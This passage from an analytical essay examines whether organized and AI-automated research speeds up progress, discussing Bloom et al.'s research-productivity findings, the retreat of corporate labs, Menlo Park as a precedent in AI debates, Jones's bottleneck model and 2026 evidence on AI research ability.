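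If organized research speeds up invention, more researchers should mean faster progress. Whether they do depends on research productivity, the rate of technical progress divided by the number of researchers producing it. Rearranged, the definition becomes an identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 percent a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose about eighteenfold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971.

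In 2014, each chip researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate of chip density as in 1971. At 2014 productivity, the 1971 workforce would have doubled chip density every 36 years instead of every two. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year on average, so the industry had to double its research workforce every ten years to keep density growing at the same rate.

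The paper's other results show the same pattern outside chips. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarizes them, though it disputes the paper's conclusion. Yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

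The one-eighteenth figure depends on measuring progress as a percentage. If chip density doubles every two years, it grows about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, so a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors per chip than one in 1971. Percentages suit economists, who measure growth in living standards the same way. But Edison promised a set number of inventions, and research productivity in Bloom's sense can fall while the number of inventions per researcher stays the same.

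Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and his co-authors infer ideas from growth rather than measuring them. Growth also depends on whether anyone uses the ideas. A better seed does nothing for crop yields if farmers don't plant it. Fort's team followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research and development (R&D) rose.

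Asterisk estimates that the average firm's patents per dollar of research spending have risen 50 percent since 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure that they rose at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which should exclude most trivial filings.

This objection is serious, but it relies on patents, which are a poor measure of how many inventions there are, as Edison's showed. The stock market value of the average patent has also fallen. Asterisk attributes this to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It could also be because the ideas have become less valuable.

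The objection works better for crops and the whole economy than for chips. Chip density is a technical measure, and slow adoption can hardly explain why chipmakers needed eighteen times as many researchers to keep raising it. The chip figures may still overstate the fall in research productivity, because semiconductor research also produces improvements other than density, such as lower power use.

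*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers another explanation, based on census data for American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It finds that R&D now raises a firm's productivity more than it used to, but that innovations probably become obsolete sooner. A company's new idea can make its rivals' technology worthless, so firms can gain a lot from research while the whole economy gains much less.

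Economists disagree about whether the trouble lies in finding ideas, using them or keeping them valuable. None of these studies shows overall progress speeding up in step with research. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay explaining the Bloom paper to non-economists, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that this alone does not lead to stagnation. Because the rate of progress equals the number of researchers times their productivity, it stays constant as long as the number of researchers grows as fast as their productivity falls.

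### Why companies withdrew from research

Corporate laboratories peaked after the Second World War. In the late 1960s AT&T's Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. But Bell Labs was unusual. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that only a small fraction of companies did research at the scientific frontier between 1945 and 1980. Others did research mainly to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere.

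From about 1980 many large companies cut back on research. Arora and colleagues report that research fell from about 30 percent of American business R&D in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015. In 2016 Du Pont closed its central laboratory, which in the 1960s had published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. But total business R&D and patenting kept growing, so companies had shifted from research to development, the work of turning known ideas into products.

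Arora thinks most companies acted rationally. In the Fuqua School of Business interview, he first cites universities, which grew so much with federal money after the war that companies no longer had to do frontier science themselves. The end of the Cold War and waning interest in space then reduced the government purchases that had helped companies develop technologies such as the laser and the microprocessor. Growing trade made it easier for competitors to profit from a discovery. Some scholars also blame hedge funds for pushing managers away from long-term work.

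Antitrust policy encouraged research by pushing dominant companies to look for new markets, but it could also cut the profits that paid for that research.

Xerox shows how a company could fail to profit from excellent research. In the 1970s its laboratory in Palo Alto developed a personal computer with a graphical interface, Ethernet networking and the laser printer. Xerox made a lot of money from the laser printer, which was close to its copier business, but it often failed to commercialize the rest, and Apple used many of the laboratory's ideas in the Macintosh. AT&T, by contrast, could afford to share its inventions because its telephone monopoly protected its main business. In 1956 it agreed to license its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor.

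Large companies' withdrawal from research probably did some damage. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) find in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* that patents now cite novel science less often, and that this decline is correlated with large companies publishing less. Startups have filled the gap in the life sciences and information technology but not in chemicals and materials, where development is slow and expensive.

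The withdrawal came too late to fully explain slower progress. The slowdown Gordon describes began around 1970, and the share of patents that combined broad technology classes in new ways began to fall in the 1950s, when corporate laboratories were still growing. By the last quarter of the century, company teams were less likely to produce such patents than teams not affiliated with a company. Hartog and colleagues suggest that coordination may have become too hard as teams grew, since the number of possible links between members rises roughly with the square of team size.

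If Arora and Belenzon are right, sustaining a research laboratory takes good scientists, good organization, and an owner that can use the results and keep enough of the profit. Using the results and keeping the profit is easiest for a large company with few competitors, working on problems close to its own business. The owner must be willing to wait years for results, but if it leaves researchers entirely alone, their work may have little to do with anything the company can sell. A company has less reason to do its own research when universities can do it instead.

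Menlo Park had some of these advantages. Western Union dominated the telegraph business and could use what Edison invented for it. In electric lighting, he had little competition from American universities. But his backers paid for particular inventions, and neither they nor Edison had much reason to keep the laboratory going once the lighting business moved to New York.

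## How Menlo Park is used in arguments about AI

Writers on AI use Edison's laboratory for quite different purposes, and most of them don't mention Menlo Park by name.

### Three uses of the precedent

In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Jason Crawford (2025), who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that a lot of invention comes from trial and error at the edge of what people already know. He cites "Edison's lab" testing thousands of filament materials, Selman Waksman screening over ten thousand strains of microbes for antibiotics, and Carl Bosch's company testing tens of thousands of catalysts for fixing nitrogen. If invention works like this, AI could speed it up without being smarter than people, by making literature reviews, simulations and tests of algorithms cheap.

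Edison is the weakest of these examples, because nearly all the filament search came after the cotton-thread lamp worked, whereas Waksman found streptomycin by screening. The filament trials were also physical, and Crawford expects AI to make real-world experiments cheap only "someday", in laboratories run by robots. His argument is much stronger for searches a computer can do by itself.

Answer.AI, a company that Jeremy Howard and Eric Ries launched in December 2023 with $10 million, used Edison's laboratory as a model for its organization. Howard (2023), in *A new old kind of R&D lab*, compares AI with electricity after Michael Faraday's discoveries, when people had a new source of power but few uses for it. He wanted a very small team of generalists to find uses for existing AI models, and he says the company is not trying to build artificial general intelligence. Howard mentions Edison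 and 1876 without naming Menlo Park. In *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, Eric Gilliam, a historian of research laboratories whom Howard asked to assess the plan, calls Menlo Park a "North Star" for the company.

Gilliam also notes that the laboratory depended too heavily on Edison, who built it largely "as a way to scale himself", and therefore recommends adding lessons from GE's laboratory, which ran many separate projects at once. Howard thinks big teams of specialists create friction, but Edison needed more than fifty men to build the lighting system. Howard answers that AI tools now let one generalist do work that used to take specialists. That may be true, but Edison's history provides no evidence either way.

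The patent study by Hartog and co-authors suggests a third use, although it concerns the corporate laboratories of the 1920s rather than Menlo Park. The study's press release, Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026), proposes that AI collaboration tools could make it easier to coordinate inventors, as those laboratories did. This is plausible if difficulty with coordination holds large teams back, but the study has no data on AI, so the proposal is a conjecture.

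Other writers compare AI with industrialization in general. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes a shift from craft to pipeline, in which AI agents propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyze results while scientists supervise. Hsu (2026), in *America's true innovation advantage*, puts AI startups in a line of American institutions that includes patent law, corporate laboratories and venture capital. He starts one part of the story in 1876, but with Bell's telephone rather than Menlo Park. The company Edison Scientific sells an "AI Scientist", a system that searches the literature, analyzes data and plans experiments. Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, give no reason for the company's name, so the name is not evidence that they had Menlo Park in mind.

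### From organized research to automated research

The precedent matters most for automated research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work of choosing, designing, running and interpreting experiments. An argument from Edison's laboratory to faster progress through automated research needs three premises:

1. Organizing research raised its output.
2. AI can supply far more research labor than people can.
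3. More research labor will speed up progress.

Menlo Park is direct evidence only about whether organizing inventors' work raised their output. There is some evidence that it did, since the laboratory developed a whole lighting system in a few years, but no one knows what the same men would have invented separately. The later patent data are consistent with this but don't show that laboratories caused the change.

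The leaders of AI companies are very confident that AI can supply the labor. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects their forecasts, including an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine will take 5 to 10 years. Crawford's reason for expecting abundant labor is more concrete. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its data centers have room for, and stop paying for them when the work is done.

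The history of twentieth-century chipmaking is less encouraging about whether more labor will speed up progress, because chipmakers needed ever more researchers just to maintain the same rate of progress. But the supply of AI labor could grow much faster than chipmakers' research productivity fell. It is harder to know whether productivity would hold up if a large number of new researchers all needed the same laboratories and computers.

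The main difference is that Edison organized human researchers, whereas AI may replace them and help build its own successors. Edison had to find, pay and train every additional experimenter, and none of his inventions could serve as a better experimenter. If AI improves AI research, each improved system can do the next round of research. Menlo Park had no such feedback loop, so its history can neither confirm nor rule out the very fast progress that some people expect from one.

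Replacing researchers also affects who learns to do research. Jeannot worries that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will train fewer students and eventually lack people who can correct the AI.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks. In his model, how much AI would speed up a field depends on the share of tasks AI does, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks, which are steps that nobody can speed up much and that therefore limit the whole process.

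In simplified form, holding the current state of the field fixed, Jones's equation is:

rate of progress ∝ [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at each task, and θ (theta) determines the kind of average. When θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. As θ falls toward minus infinity, the average approaches the output of the weakest task. Jones assumes that θ is negative, so research always has some bottlenecks.

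The limit on the speed-up is strictest when every project needs a fixed amount of each step and the steps follow one another. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 80 days of the work and does it ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than 5 times as fast.

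| Share of the work AI does | AI's speed | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10 times | 28 days | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 5% | 100 times | about 95 days | 1.05 times |

Extending AI from 80 to 90 percent of the work helps more than making it ten times faster. The last row is an example from *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, where Blekhman supposes that reviewing literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project.

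This case is too pessimistic for most laboratories, which can use the money they save on fast steps to add people or equipment to slow ones. Jones thinks θ is about −1 in a typical field. If θ is −1 and the laboratory spends its budget in the best way, his formula gives a speed-up of 4.9 in the 80 percent example, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 25. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on θ. The estimate of −1 may not apply to AI, because it comes from a study that varied the people on research teams, not the machines.

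Jones offers rougher evidence that bottlenecks are strong. A computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation for a big regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. He expects AI to matter most in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and less in drug development or particle physics. AI would have to take over about half the tasks humans now do to produce a tenfold acceleration, however good it was at those tasks. This assumes his typical θ and plausible starting values for today's research.

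### The evidence from 2026

Mathematics fits Jones's prediction well. Jeannot recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane that lie one unit apart. The model needed no laboratory, and mathematicians could check the proof by reading it.

AI research is a harder case because it needs experiments, although they run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose those experiments. Each model was given eight research problems, such as curating training data, and decided what to try. In every run, the same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Each run had at most 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt at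 each problem.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. Roughly speaking, it needed 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved with 40. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. Opus 5.5 also cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts.

The models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they are getting much quicker at reaching an expert's result. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, which much research does not.

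TasteVal resembles the job Edison gave Wilson Howell, who received a problem and chose his own experiments. Edison's own job of choosing the problems seems harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That test would mark down a good idea that no human had thought of, so it is weaker evidence than Hall and Myers's result.

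Better experiments do not guarantee that a whole laboratory moves faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

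Both statements could be true. AI may do a lot of useful work while slower steps limit overall progress, or it may be keeping progress steady as the problems get harder. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment and addressed the overall pace, whereas "a major factor" could mean almost any amount. The finding could already be out of date, though, since Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to the lab's faster launch schedule.

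AI seems to have moved the bottleneck in research toward the laboratory bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a survey of 637 scientists. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted over two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The study recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Menlo Park had the opposite problem in January 1879, when men at the benches were waiting for Edison's ideas.

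Checking AI's output also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Robots may eventually help with lab work, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that so far they can automate some chemistry experiments but little else, and that work with animals is much harder.

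### Epoch AI's objection

The research organization Epoch AI thinks the debate gives research too much importance. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts from US labor productivity, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to private and public R&D together, and about half to investment in more capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

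Epoch AI adds that research will be hard to automate completely. It lists fourteen tasks that medical scientists do and judges that just six need only abstract reasoning. By the time AI can handle the rest, such as preparing tissue samples, it should be able to do most other jobs. Even in AI research, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop any runaway improvement fairly soon, though it admits that no one has a good estimate of how strong that limit is.

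The best reply is that much of the growth Epoch AI credits to capital may depend on earlier inventions. Edison's first New York power station, for example, cost more than the research behind it. Growth accounting treats the station as capital investment, although no one would have built it without the research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data may understate research, but answers that even on generous estimates, extra R&D spending is only about half as powerful as extra labor. That is a good answer about where most of AI's value will come from, but it doesn't show that research will speed up only a little. Epoch AI accepts that fully automating R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

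AI can also speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. In Jones's strictest case, doing 80 percent of the work ten times as fast still makes a project 3.6 times as fast. And if AI chooses experiments better, each hour of computing yields more, which partly offsets the shortage that Epoch AI expects. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. This raised the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration from better research judgment alone from 51 to 88 percent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and hold inside the leading laboratories. The reply is therefore promising for AI research but much weaker for medicine, where scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test.
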